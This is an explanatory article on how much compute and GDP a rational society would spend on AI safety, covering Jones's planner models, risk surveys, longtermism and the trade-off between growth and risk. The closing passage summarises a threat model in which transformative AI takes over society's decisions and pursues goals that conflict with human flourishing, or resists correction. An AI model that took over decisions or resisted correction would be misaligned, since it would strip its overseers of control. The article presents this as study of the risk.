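# How much compute a rational society would devote to AI safety versus capabilities

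## The allocation problem and the economic terms it needs

The allocation of compute to AI safety is the problem, in economics and AI policy, of deciding how much of the computing power available for AI should go to making models safe, when it could also be used to make them more capable or to run them for paying customers. Compute means the specialised chips on which developers train, study and run AI models, and the time on those chips. A society has a limited stock of it at any moment because new chips and data centres take time to build, so compute used for safety research this month is unavailable for other uses.

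In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, sorts a laboratory's compute into three uses: serving customers, capability research and safety research. Serving customers means running finished models, which engineers call inference, to do paid work such as answering questions and writing code. Capability research means training stronger models and running experiments to find better methods. Safety research aims to make models less likely to cause catastrophe. It includes alignment (getting a model to pursue the goals its developers intend), interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and testing.

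Compute is divided among serving customers (inference), capability research and safety research, so if i, x and s are their respective fractions, i + x + s = 1. An extra percentage point for safety can come out of capability research, which delays stronger models, or out of inference, which reduces service to customers now but keeps stronger models on schedule. *How to pace the US frontier*, a policy proposal from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, would have the government set minimum shares for customers and for safety research and leave companies the rest for capabilities. If the customer minimum were 100 percent, the rule would amount to a pause.

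Actual accounts have more than three columns. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, want AI companies to publish audited figures for their compute, and give a hypothetical example: 19 percent for serving customers, 4 percent for classifiers that watch for misuse, 64 percent for capability research, 4 percent for other research and 7 percent idle. Counting the classifiers as safety would double the safety figure. Work that serves both purposes is harder to classify, because safety research sometimes also makes models more capable, an effect known as capability spillover. Larsen and Dean count any compute that improves capabilities as capabilities compute, whatever else it does. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, consider the boundary too fuzzy for an exact classification, and would rather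 count too much as capabilities than too little. Under rules like these, a company's official safety share leaves out some work that reduces risk.

### Which total the share refers to

A safety share is a fraction, and writers on the subject use at least four different denominators. *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?* (2025), by the Stanford economist Charles Jones, uses GDP because it considers spending by a whole economy. Pledges and proposals may instead use a research budget (salaries included), research compute, or all of a company's compute.

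One company's figures show how much this matters. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates from press reports that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, spent $9.7 billion in 2025. This included $4.1 billion on compute for research and $2.7 billion on compute for inference, leaving $2.9 billion for staff and everything else. Suppose a laboratory with the same spending put $250 million of compute into safety research.

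| Total | Size | $250 million as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Research compute | $4.1 billion | 6.1 percent |
| All compute | $6.8 billion | 3.7 percent |
| Research budget, if all non-compute spending counts as research | $7.0 billion | 3.6 percent |
| United States GDP | about $29 trillion | 0.0009 percent |

The research-budget row understates safety's share because it counts the total broadly but leaves the pay of safety researchers out of the $250 million. One percent of American GDP is about $290 billion, some thirty times everything this laboratory spent in the year. Spending one percent of GDP on safety would therefore take far more money than spending a third of research compute on it, even though the two recommendations can sound similar and the second can sound bolder.

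A definition of "all compute" must also specify whose compute it covers. According to Epoch AI, the leading laboratories do not use most of the world's AI compute, although OpenAI and Anthropic appear to be adding to theirs faster than the industry as a whole. A rule that binds only the leading laboratories would therefore not cover most of society's chips. A constant share of compute can also be a growing amount. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) describes a scenario in which a laboratory's compute doubles every six months, so the amount it devotes to safety at a constant 5 percent doubles as well.

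### The social planner, and what "rational" means

Economists usually approach such questions by imagining a social planner, a decision-maker who controls the whole allocation and has no private interests. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023) uses a standard objective, in which the planner adds up the wellbeing of everyone alive in each year, gives later years somewhat less weight, weights each possible future by its probability, and chooses the course with the highest total. A rational society in this sense maximises expected discounted welfare under stated values.

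The words "under stated values" matter because two planners who agree on every fact can settle on different safety shares without either being mistaken. One may care more about people not yet born, or get less out of extra wealth. Jones points to a value judgement that is easy to miss: his planner treats the certain death of a tenth of the population as equivalent to a one-in-ten chance that everyone dies, since each person faces the same odds either way. Many people feel that the second is worse, and a planner who agreed would be more cautious.

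Gan's planner has a narrower role, that of a regulator who minimises the risk of catastrophe while keeping the loss of customer services under a fixed cap and the delay to new capabilities under a deadline. This set-up doesn't put a price on lives. It finds the safest policy within those limits, whereas Jones's planner also decides how much to sacrifice. The catastrophe is human extinction in Jones's model and an irreversible loss of human control over AI in Gan's. Both are existential risks, a term that covers extinction and any equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects.

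The planner's share is a standard for judging what companies and governments do, but a poor prediction of it. A laboratory that takes a risk with everyone's lives collects much of the gain and bears only a small part of the possible loss. Jones calls the external effects of the laboratories' choices huge, and thinks the outcome without intervention is almost certainly Pareto inefficient, meaning that some other arrangement would leave somebody better off and nobody worse off. Governments have their own reasons to depart from the planner's share, one being that each answers only to its own country's voters.

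### Hazard and survival

Risk that builds up over time needs its own arithmetic. The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that the catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. Adding up the hazard rate over a period gives the cumulative hazard, H. The chance of getting through the period is exp(−H), and the chance of catastrophe is

P = 1 − exp(−H).

Gan gives the example of a hazard of 1 percent a month for a year, which makes H = 0.12 and P, the chance of catastrophe, about 11 percent. P is slightly below 12 percent because the hazard in later months applies only if the world has survived the earlier ones. Over ten years the gap is wide, with H at 1.2 and P at 70 percent.

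The same arithmetic makes "halving the risk" ambiguous. Halving the hazard roughly halves the probability in the one-year case, from 11 to 6 percent, but lowers it only from 70 to 45 percent in the ten-year case. Gan measures the output of safety research by how much it reduces the hazard, while Jones uses the probability of extinction directly, so their figures for the effectiveness of safety work are not interchangeable when risks are large. Some hazard comes from time spent at a given level of technology (state risk), and some comes from each advance to a new level (transition risk).

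### Prices for life, wealth and time

To compare a cut in risk with the consumption given up to achieve it, the planner needs both in the same units. The usual method is to use the value of a statistical life, which is the money people give up for a small cut in their chance of death, divided by the size of the cut. If people will pay $100 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, the value is $10 million, about the figure American government agencies use. Jones estimates that, with consumption of $56,000 a person, an average American's remaining life is worth around 180 years of consumption. His earlier paper divides the $10 million over forty remaining years and gets $250,000 for one year of life, or about six times yearly consumption, using a somewhat lower consumption figure. These values are based on small risks to one person at a time, so applying them to a risk that everybody would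 die at once is a further step. They also leave out people not yet born.

How the trade-off shifts as people grow richer depends on the curvature of utility. Utility measures how well off a person is at a given level of consumption, c. Curvature, written γ (gamma), sets how fast the value of extra consumption falls as c rises. In the utility functions Jones uses, an extra dollar is worth c^(−γ), so when consumption doubles, the next dollar is worth half as much if γ = 1 (the logarithmic case) and a quarter as much if γ = 2.

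As people get richer, further consumption adds much less to utility when γ = 2 than in the logarithmic case. Jones's calibration sets average American consumption today at 1, the utility of being dead at 0 and the value of a year of life at six years' consumption. Utility is then 6 + log c in the logarithmic case and 7 − 1/c when γ = 2. Every doubling of consumption adds about 0.7 to logarithmic utility. When γ = 2, the first doubling raises utility from 6 to 6.5, and utility never reaches 7, however rich people become. Even unlimited wealth would then improve a year of life by no more than a sixth over what an average American has now.

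When γ = 2, the value of extra consumption falls faster as people get richer, so the value of life measured in consumption rises faster. A society twice as rich as today's would value a year of life at 13 times yearly consumption with γ = 2, compared with 6.7 times in the logarithmic case. Economists mostly consider γ values of 1 and above relevant, but that range leaves plenty of room for disagreement.

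Discounting determines how much later benefits count relative to present ones. Jones's 2025 paper multiplies a benefit by 0.99 for each year of delay, while Gan uses a discount rate of 3 percent a year. A benefit a hundred years away keeps 37 percent of its weight under Jones's discounting and about 5 percent under Gan's. The choice of rate hardly matters over the eighteen months of Gan's main scenario, because 3 percent a year removes only about 4 percent of a benefit's weight in that time. Whether to count future generations at all is a separate decision. Jones gives them no weight in his baseline in order to find out how much safety spending the interests of living people can justify.

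With these pieces the planner's aim fits on one line:

W = ∫ exp(−ρt) · exp(−H(t)) · N(t) · u(c(t)) dt.

Here ρ is the discount rate, H(t) the cumulative hazard up to time t, N(t) the number of people alive and u(c(t)) the utility each of them gets from consumption. Safety spending lowers c today and H in every later year. Capability research may raise both later consumption and the hazard. A steady hazard of 1 percent a year reduces the weight of later years exactly as much as adding one percentage point to the discount rate would, but a society can spend money to lower the hazard.

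### Risk elasticity

How much safety spending can reduce the risk is an empirical question. The usual measure is the risk elasticity, which is the percentage fall in risk that follows from a one percent rise in safety spending. Jones writes it as −δ′(x)·x/δ(x), where x is spending and δ(x) is the resulting probability of extinction. In a rough first calculation, he takes 0.01 as a plausible lower bound. At that value, one percent more spending lowers a 1 percent risk to 0.9999 percent. If the elasticity stayed at 0.01, doubling the safety budget would remove 0.7 percent of the risk. At a constant elasticity of 0.5, it would remove 29 percent.

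The elasticity need not stay constant as spending changes, though, so a value for it means little without the level of spending at which it applies. In the functional form Jones later uses, some of the risk remains however much society spends, and each additional dollar removes less risk than the one before. And because the formula multiplies by x, the elasticity is zero when a society spends nothing on safety, even if the first dollar would do more good than any later one.

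Gan applies a related quantity, safety productivity, to a laboratory's compute. It is how much a month of safety research lowers all later hazard. Gan says nobody has measured it. Every model of the safety share needs some number here, and modellers have mostly had to choose one by judgement.

### Where the answers part

Economists who begin with the value of life treat safety spending as a kind of insurance, which living people might buy for their own sake even if their descendants aren't counted. Others emphasize that slower progress postpones higher incomes and perhaps longer lives, and ask how much risk those gains are worth. Some growth theorists study how a society's willingness to pay for safety changes as it gets richer. AI researchers and companies have more often proposed a fixed share, with less modeling to support it. Gan (2026) formulates the problem for a single laboratory dividing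 its chips.

Some of the disagreement is about values, above all γ and the weight given to the future. More of it probably comes from the lack of evidence about the risk elasticity. The answers also depend on what anyone can know about safety productivity when choosing a share, and on whether safety research is short of compute rather than people or good ideas. Finally, a company that moves chips from capabilities to safety has to worry about rivals, unlike a planner who controls every laboratory.

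## Safety spending as insurance for present and future lives

People already pay to lower their chances of dying, and the simplest argument for a large safety budget applies the same prices to AI. Jones starts from the $10 million that American agencies use for a statistical life. At that price, avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000). If the danger falls within the next two decades, society can spread the payment over twenty years, at $5,000 per person each year, which Jones rounds to 5 percent of GDP. The spending is like an insurance premium that people pay for their own sake, but it lowers the chance of the disaster instead of funding a payout, which nobody would be left to collect.

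The 5 percent is a ceiling because it is what removing the whole risk would be worth. A programme that removes half the risk is worth half as much.

Jones compares this with Covid-19. The United States gave up economic activity worth nearly 4 percent of GDP during a pandemic with a mortality risk of around 0.3 percent, and he thinks the risk from AI is at least that large. He admits that the analogy is limited, because the pandemic was short and few people believe that 4 percent was the optimal amount. Taken literally, the comparison also supports spending less than 5 percent a year. Paying 4 percent of one year's GDP to avoid a 0.3 percent risk is equivalent to paying 13 percent to avoid a 1 percent risk, or about 0.7 percent a year for twenty years. Jones, Robert Hall and Peter Klenow had earlier calculated that, at a mortality rate of 0.44 percent, Americans should have been willing to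 pay 28 percent of a year's GDP to avoid the pandemic altogether. Scaled up in the same way, that is about 3 percent a year.

### From a price on life to a share of GDP

What the $100,000 leaves out is how much risk the money removes. To include it, Jones has a planner divide income y over some period between consumption c and safety spending x. If the catastrophe happens, it happens at the end of the period, with probability δ(x). The planner maximises

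u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) · β · V, where c + x = y.

V is the wellbeing people can expect after the period if they survive, and β discounts it to the present. One more dollar for safety costs u′(c) in wellbeing now and brings an expected gain of −δ′(x)·β·V later. The planner should keep spending until the two are equal:

u′(c) = −δ′(x) · β · V.

Multiplying both sides by x, dividing by c·u′(c) and writing the result in terms of the risk elasticity gives

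s/(1 − s) = η · δ · v.

Here s is the safety share of GDP, η is the risk elasticity, δ is the risk, and v = βV/(c·u′(c)) is the value of survival relative to consumption. The equation uses the values of η and δ at the planner's chosen level of spending, so it describes the best share without fully solving for it.

Suppose a single decade carries a 1 percent risk and survival is worth 15 decades of consumption. Jones values a remaining life at 180 years of consumption, or 18 decades, but people have fewer years left by the end of the decade, and with discounting his figure drops to about 12. With an elasticity of 0.5, the right-hand side is 0.5 × 0.01 × 15 = 0.075, so the share is about 7 percent of GDP. An elasticity of 0.1 gives about 1.5 percent. For small shares the relation is close to proportional, so an error of a factor of five in any of the three inputs changes the answer by a factor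 of nearly five.

Jones's own quick estimate multiplies an elasticity of 0.01, a risk of 1 percent and a survival value of 180 to get 1.8 percent of GDP. His July 2025 slides get the same result with an elasticity of 0.1 and a risk of 0.1 percent. But the 180 is measured in years, which suits a planner deciding on one year's spending, while Jones defines the elasticity for spending sustained over the whole period. If that period is a decade, survival is worth 18 decades, and either set of inputs gives 0.18 percent.

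### Jones's scenarios and simulations

The baseline of Jones's full model assumes a 1 percent risk after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, with diminishing returns, and spending a full year's GDP would lower it to 0.75 percent. The baseline also sets curvature γ to 2 and gives no weight to descendants. Under these assumptions, the optimal spending is 15.8 percent of GDP every year for a decade, which leaves a risk of 0.67 percent.

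Changing one input at a time changes the share considerably, but it never falls below 5 percent. The share is 8.3 percent if the initial risk is half as large and 23.2 percent if it is twice as large. It is 5.9 percent if spending can remove only a fifth of the risk, and 7.2 percent if spending a year's GDP eliminates only a fifth of the removable risk. It is 16.9 percent a year if the danger is five years away and 10.2 percent if it is twenty years away, because there are more years in which to spend.

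Jones then ran 10 million simulations, drawing each input at random. The initial risk ranged from 0 to 2 percent, the removable share of that risk from 0 to 100 percent, and the fraction of the removable share that spending a year's GDP would eliminate from 0 to 99 percent. The value of life ranged from $5 million to $15 million and the period from 5 to 20 years. He repeated the simulations with some weight on descendants, and again with a wider range of risk.

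| Simulation | Average share of GDP | Runs with a share of zero | Runs with a share of 1 percent or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living people only, risk up to 2 percent | 8.1 percent | 33.1 percent | 65.1 percent |
| One future generation added | 18.4 percent | 15.0 percent | 84.2 percent |
| Living people only, risk up to 10 percent | 20.7 percent | 12.8 percent | 86.5 percent |

In the first set, optimal spending is below 1 percent in about 35 percent of cases, nearly always because it is exactly zero. It is zero when even the first dollar reduces risk too little to be worth spending. In Jones's baseline, this happens if the initial risk is 0.1 percent or if spending is one-fifth as effective.

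These shares are too high on Jones's own figures because of the same mismatch between years and decades. His model measures spending in ten-year blocks of GDP but the value of survival in single years of consumption, so it overstates the value of survival by a factor of ten. He values removing all the removable risk in the baseline at 60 percent of one year's GDP, which is 6 percent a year over ten years, yet his optimal share is 15.8 percent a year. At that share, society would spend about 1.6 years' GDP over the decade on a cut in risk worth about 0.4 of a year's GDP.

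In the ten-year scenarios, putting both in decades has the same effect as dividing the risk by ten. The share falls to zero in the baseline and in every other scenario that gives descendants no weight. It is roughly 5 percent in the one scenario that includes a future generation. More than four-fifths of the runs in the main simulations would give zero, compared with the third that Jones reports. With risks of up to 10 percent, about half would give zero.

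The corrected model still supports heavy spending if the risk is larger. With the other baseline inputs unchanged, safety spending becomes worthwhile once the ten-year risk passes about 2.4 percent. The best share of GDP to spend is 8.3 percent at a risk of 5 percent and 15.8 percent, the same as Jones's figure, at a risk of 10 percent.

The first $100 billion could still be worth spending at a 1 percent risk, even though the baseline gives zero. The baseline assumes that spending a whole year of American output would remove only a quarter of the risk. If $100 billion instead lowered the risk from 1 percent to 0.9 percent, the reduction would be worth $3.4 trillion for 340 million Americans at $10 million a life. In his August 2025 slides, Jones calls spending about $100 billion, a third of one percent of GDP, straightforward to justify. That smaller claim can still hold after the correction,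 provided the early spending works much better than his baseline assumes.

In an interview with Gilson (2026), Jones still favored the larger estimates. He put the optimum at 1 percent of GDP or more, over $310 billion a year, and said "the right number is way bigger than anything we're spending now". His claim that spending should be far higher than it is now is easier to defend than the average of 8 percent.

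### How large the risk is

Jones means his 1 percent to be conservative. The best-known source of higher figures is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025), which surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023. One question asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which reused the question, reports that 1,321 of the researchers answered it. Their answers had a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent.

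The planner cannot use either figure directly in the formula. The question set no deadline, but the planner needs the risk for the period when the money is spent. The question also covered disempowerment, which would not necessarily kill anyone, so the value of a statistical life is a poor measure of the loss. Finally, having published papers on AI does not make the respondents good forecasters of its consequences.

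Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* suggested the survey may have been biased toward alarm. The economist Danial Lashkari, in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, lists overconfidence and sensitivity to wording among the possible biases. He also quotes Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American AI society, who thought many of the questions came from the perspective of people already worried about extinction. These criticisms are reasons to trust the 5 percent estimate less, but they don't provide a better one.

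Forecasting tournaments at least produce estimates for specific dates. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting world events. Rose Hadshar, writing with the institute, reports their estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe, defined as one that kills more than a tenth of humanity. The superforecasters gave 0.01 percent by 2030 and 2.13 percent by 2100, and the experts gave 0.35 percent and 12 percent. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate on 38 questions settled by mid-2025, which gives little reason to trust one group over the other. Accuracy over three years may also be weak evidence of accuracy about 2100.

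Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* covers a smaller project with 22 people chosen because they disagreed. The worried group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 percent, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12 percent.

The newest estimates depend on how fast AI improves. For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed experts in May and June 2026, again about catastrophes that kill more than a tenth of the people alive. If progress is slow and AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, the median expert puts the risk at 0.08 percent by 2030, 1 percent by 2050 and 2 percent by 2100. If AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by 2030, the figures are 1, 5 and 10 percent. The rise from 1 to 5 percent between 2030 and 2050 is about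 2 percent a decade. The risk of extinction must be lower, since most catastrophes of this kind would leave survivors, but an extinction risk of 1 percent a decade is not an extreme reading of these answers.

In the worked example, with survival worth 15 decades of consumption, different views of the risk over one decade lead to these shares of GDP:

| Risk over the decade | Share if elasticity is 0.5 | Share if elasticity is 0.1 |
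|---|---|---|
| 0.01 percent | 0.075 percent | 0.015 percent |
| 0.1 percent | 0.7 percent | 0.15 percent |
| 1 percent | 7 percent | 1.5 percent |
| 5 percent | 27 percent | 7 percent |

Someone who puts the risk at 0.01 percent should still accept US spending of about $22 billion a year with the higher elasticity, or $4 billion with the lower. The first sum is more than twice Anthropic's total spending in 2025. Under Jones's risk function, however, this person's spending share is zero, even before any correction of units. The results differ because a constant elasticity makes the first dollars extremely effective, and his function does not.

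A planner who cannot tell which forecasters are right has to average their estimates, and high estimates weigh heavily in an average. Suppose the planner gives the sceptics' estimate of 0.12 percent a 95 percent chance of being correct and the worried group's estimate of 20 percent a 5 percent chance. The combined risk over the whole period to 2100 is 1.1 percent, nine times the sceptics' figure. The risk per decade is much smaller, but even a 5 percent chance that the worried group is right makes the danger too large to treat as negligible. Lashkari raises the possibility of a planner who dislikes not knowing the odds and prepares for the worst plausible estimate. That planner would spend even more, provided the spending reduced the risk.

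Growiec and Prettner (2025) find in *The Economics of p(doom)* that a planner would give up at least 10 percent of consumption every year to avoid even a 1 percent risk of catastrophe from AI. The planner compares a future in which society faces the risk with one in which it gets the benefits of AI without the danger but gives up that consumption every year forever. The 10 percent therefore measures the value of complete safety. A planner choosing a research budget would still have to multiply that value by the fraction of the risk that research can remove.

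### Whether extinction is the sum of everyone's deaths

Jones puts a monetary value on extinction by adding up individual deaths. In *Existential AI risk*, her published comment on his chapter, Chevalier (2025) agrees that society should invest significantly, but she doubts that governments value protection from extinction this highly. She uses asteroids, which could also kill everyone, as a test case.

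She puts the chance of an asteroid collision fatal to all or a substantial part of the United States at 2.4 in a million per year. She guesses that American planetary defence, including a 2022 mission that changed an asteroid's path, has halved this risk. Over ten years, that is a reduction of 12 in a million, or about 4,000 expected deaths avoided in a population of 340 million, at a cost of around $3 billion. The implied value of a life is about $0.75 million, a tenth of the $7.5 million that Jones uses for a life at the end of his ten-year period.

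If survival were worth a tenth as much in the worked example, the shares would fall from 7 and 1.5 percent to about 0.7 and 0.15 percent. Whether a rational society should use the lower value depends on why asteroid spending is so small. Perhaps people regard extinction as less bad than the sum of the deaths. Chevalier also suggests that the public may have trouble judging very small probabilities, and she notes that countries can leave the cost to others. The last two explanations are a mistake and a failure of cooperation, which a planner is supposed to correct. In a 2023 poll, only 9 percent of American adults thought NASA should not do asteroid work at all, so indifference seems unlikely to fully explain the low spending. Her calculation is better evidence of what governments will pay than of what they should pay.

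Climate change is a precedent for higher spending. Lashkari cites an estimate that the United States spends between 0.6 and 1.2 percent of GDP on mitigation and prevention, though climate trends are more predictable than AI's. He also puts total AI investment at around 1 percent of American GDP at the time of his comments. A safety budget of 8 percent of GDP would have been about eight times that investment, and it is hard to see what most of the money could have bought.

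### Counting future generations

Extinction would also prevent future generations from being born, so Jones adds the value of their lives to V. He assumes only modest altruism, counting one future generation the size of today's population. A newborn's life counts for twice the remaining life of a 40-year-old, so including this generation makes survival about three times as valuable. In the worked example, the value of survival rises from 15 to 45 decades of consumption. The safety share rises from 7 to 18 percent with an elasticity of 0.5, or from 1.5 to 4.3 percent with an elasticity of 0.1.

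Many philosophers also count the lives of future generations. The classic statement of this view is Nick Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003), which considers how many people could live if humanity eventually settled other star systems. The number is so large that every year of delay forgoes an enormous amount of worthwhile life. Bostrom nevertheless concludes that anyone who adds up wellbeing across all possible lives should put reducing extinction risk far ahead of speed. If the settled future lasts a billion years, a year's delay loses a billionth of it, while extinction loses all of it. Lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point is then worth a delay of ten million years.

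In the share formula, this reasoning makes v enormous. With a 1 percent risk and an elasticity of 0.5, the share passes half of GDP once survival is worth 200 decades of consumption, only about thirteen times what it is worth to living people alone. With Bostrom's numbers, the share is close to 100 percent. In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley think governments should therefore not rely on the argument. It would require reducing the risk even if people alive now had to make extreme sacrifices, and democratic governments can't do that. They think ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies spending much more to reduce catastrophic risks than governments do now, and they would base policy on that analysis.

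David Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, disputes the size of v. He extends a model by Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski in which every century has the same value, w, and the same risk of extinction, r. A society that survives this century can expect to last 1/r centuries, counting this one. If the risk is 20 percent per century, that is five centuries, far less than Bostrom's billion years.

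Suppose safety work cuts this century's risk r by a fraction f. The probability of survival rises by f·r, and survival is worth w/r, so the gain is f·r·w/r = f·w, which doesn't depend on the risk. Removing all of this century's risk is worth one century of human life, whether the risk was 1 percent or 20 percent. A cut of one percentage point is worth a whole century if the risk is 1 percent every century, but only a twentieth of a century if the risk is 20 percent, because a later disaster will probably destroy what the cut saved. People who expect humanity to remain in great danger indefinitely therefore have less reason than optimists to pay for a given percentage-point reduction now.

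We can see how this changes the share by assuming that each future century counts for as much as Jones's future generation (30 decades of consumption) and that this decade's AI risk is still 1 percent.

| Who counts | Value of survival, in decades of consumption | Share if elasticity is 0.5 | Share if elasticity is 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living people only | 15 | 7 percent | 1.5 percent |
| One future generation as well | 45 | 18 percent | 4.3 percent |
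| All future centuries, each with a 20 percent risk | 135 | 40 percent | 12 percent |
| All future centuries, each with a 1 percent risk | 2,985 | 94 percent | 75 percent |

The largest shares are rough estimates because they hold v fixed while consumption falls sharply. With γ = 2, giving up consumption hurts more as people get poorer, so the 94 percent share falls to 77 percent. But the gap between the last two rows comes entirely from beliefs about dangers centuries away.

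Defenders of the long-term argument can answer that we live in what philosophers call a time of perils, when risk is high but will soon fall permanently to a very low level. If so, surviving this century gives humanity the prospect of a very long future, and Bostrom's conclusion holds again. Thorstad argues that defenders must give reasons to expect this fall, since high risk today doesn't show that risk will be low later. AI fits the hypothesis if its danger is mostly transition risk, which ends once society has learned to control the technology, but fits poorly if every later generation will also have to manage the danger.

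The case based on living people depends much less on this dispute. A risk of 20 percent a century is about 2 percent a decade, which takes only a few percent off the expected remaining life of someone with forty years left, so the first row of the table hardly changes for that person. But as Bostrom pointed out, anyone who counts only people now alive has a reason to want faster progress, because it might let those people live much longer.

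## The case for accepting some risk in return for growth

A society that refused every risk from AI would give up higher incomes, faster science and perhaps much longer lives. People alive today would bear those losses, so society has to weigh them against the danger. In *The AI Dilemma*, Jones (2024) considers a technology that speeds up growth but may kill everyone, and works out how long a society should keep using it. Society can choose to do without AI in this model, while his later work on safety budgets takes AI as given.

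### How long to run a dangerous technology

AI raises consumption per person at a rate g for as long as society runs it, and each year of use carries a probability δ of extinction. After T years, consumption has grown from c₀ to c₀·exp(gT), and the chance that humanity has survived is exp(−δT). To keep the problem simple, Jones has all the growth and all the risk arrive at once, after which the survivors consume the higher amount forever. The planner chooses T to maximise

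exp(−δT) · u(c₀ · exp(gT)).

One more year of use adds a fraction g to consumption in every later year. It also brings a probability δ of losing all those years, each of which is worth v(c) times a year's consumption. Running the AI for longer is therefore worthwhile as long as

δ · v(c) < g.

Population and the discount rate don't affect the decision because they scale the gain and the loss equally. In the United States today, a year of life is worth about 6 times a year's consumption, a ratio called v, so AI that brings 10 percent growth is worth using only if the yearly existential risk is below 1.7 percent. As people get richer, v rises, and the planner stops using AI once v reaches g/δ, the growth rate divided by the yearly risk.

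With a yearly risk of 1 percent, that point comes when a year of life is worth ten years of consumption. The curvature of utility, γ, determines how much richer people must become before they value life that highly.

| γ | Years of use | Rise in consumption | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (logarithmic) | 40 | 55-fold | 33 percent |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57-fold | 4 percent |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27-fold | 2 percent |

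A planner with logarithmic utility would accept a one-in-three chance of ending humanity for a 55-fold rise in living standards. By comparison, American income per person has risen about 18-fold since 1870. But if the yearly risk is 2 percent, none of the three planners uses the AI. Jones says he made up both risk figures for illustration, so the table is better evidence of how sensitive the answer is than of how much risk to take.

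Poorer people have reason to accept more risk in return for growth. With γ = 2, someone who consumes half as much as the average American values a year of life at 2.5 times their own yearly consumption, and would accept a risk of up to 4 percent a year for 10 percent growth. Someone who consumes twice the average would accept only 0.8 percent. So a planner for the whole world would accept more risk than a planner for the United States, provided the growth reached the poor.

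### The break-even risk

A single gamble makes the effect of γ easier to see. AI either kills everyone immediately, with probability δ, or multiplies everyone's consumption by M forever. Without AI, consumption stays at today's level, which counts as 1. The gamble is worth taking if (1 − δ)·u(M) is greater than u(1), so the highest acceptable risk is

δ* = 1 − u(1)/u(M).

With the utility functions given earlier, u(1) is 6. In the logarithmic case, δ* is log M/(6 + log M), and with γ = 2 it is (1 − 1/M)/(7 − 1/M). With γ = 3, u(M) is 6.5 − 1/(2M²).

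| Consumption multiple M | Logarithmic | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 percent | 8 percent | 6 percent |
| 10 | 28 percent | 13 percent | 8 percent |
| 100 | 43 percent | 14 percent | 8 percent |
| Unlimited | 100 percent | 14 percent | 8 percent |

The three planners nearly agree about a doubling of income but disagree about wealth on a scale that nobody has experienced. Economists estimate γ from choices over much smaller sums. The bottom of the logarithmic column would justify any risk short of certain death in return for infinite consumption. Jones finds this unappealing, which is one of his reasons for preferring γ above 1.

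But the ceiling at γ = 2 may be too low. Tom Houlden's *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk': An Extension for EAs* (2024) cites the economist Philip Trammell's point that a person with unlimited wealth can live better today than they could have a thousand years ago, because they can buy better medicines and other new products. If AI keeps inventing such things, the best possible life improves, and the acceptable risk goes up.

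Growth that would have happened without AI lowers the acceptable level of risk. In a more detailed version of the model, Jones assumes 2 percent growth without AI, and the cutoff for γ = 2 falls from 14 to 7 percent. If AI brings 10 percent growth instead of unlimited wealth, the cutoff is 4.9 percent with γ = 2, 1.9 percent with γ = 3, and 35 percent with nearly logarithmic utility. Jones's 2025 slides summarise the published results as 2 percent or less for the two cautious cases.

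### Longer lives

Extra consumption adds less and less to the value of a year of life, but extra years don't lose value this way. In Jones's richer model, a future with constant consumption is worth u/(r + m), where u is the utility of a year of life, r is a discount rate of 1 percent, net of births, and m is each person's yearly chance of dying, also 1 percent. If AI halves m, r + m falls from 2 to 1.5 percent, which makes the future a third more valuable. The break-even risk from lower mortality alone is 1 − 1.5/2, or 25 percent, whatever the value of γ.

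With medical gains and 10 percent growth together, the cutoff is 29 percent for γ = 2 and 26.5 percent for γ = 3. Without the medical gains, these planners would have refused a risk of 5 percent. Jones told SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, that the jump surprised him. In his explanation, ordinary mortality and extinction are "in the same units" because a person who might die of cancer or of AI cares only about the total chance of dying.

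The result depends on a large medical improvement, since halving mortality in the model doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. Jones thinks AI that could raise growth to 10 percent would surely reduce mortality too, but the model assumes the size of the reduction.

Medical gains also reverse the effect of caring more about the future. Without them, a lower discount rate makes the planner more cautious, because extinction destroys more of what the planner values. With them, Jones finds cutoffs above 90 percent when r is −0.45 percent, because the divisor falls from 0.55 to 0.05 percent and the future becomes eleven times as valuable. This extreme result comes from dividing by a number close to zero, in a model where lower mortality makes the population grow faster forever. When he instead fixes the number of births and doubles the length of each life, the planner would accept at most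 a 50 percent risk in return for the longer lives.

Growiec and Prettner (2025) argue that births can partly or fully make up for individual deaths, but nothing can make up for extinction. A planner who wants humanity to continue would therefore accept added extinction risk only if it prevented more than one cancer death for each expected death from extinction. Someone who counts only the people now alive can reject this argument, because later births do nothing for those who have died.

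### Why another model tolerates far less risk

Growiec and Prettner's other paper, *The Economics of p(doom)*, breaks the danger into four probabilities. Transformative AI, which could do all economically valuable work, arrives with probability p₁ and takes over society's main decisions with probability p₂. Its goals conflict with human flourishing from the start with probability p₃. If they don't, they may go wrong later in a system that resists correction, with probability p₄. The chance of doom is then

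p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄.

Setting all four to one half gives 19 percent. In this model, explosive growth requires the takeover because human decision-makers would slow the economy, so a society cannot get the full benefits while keeping control.

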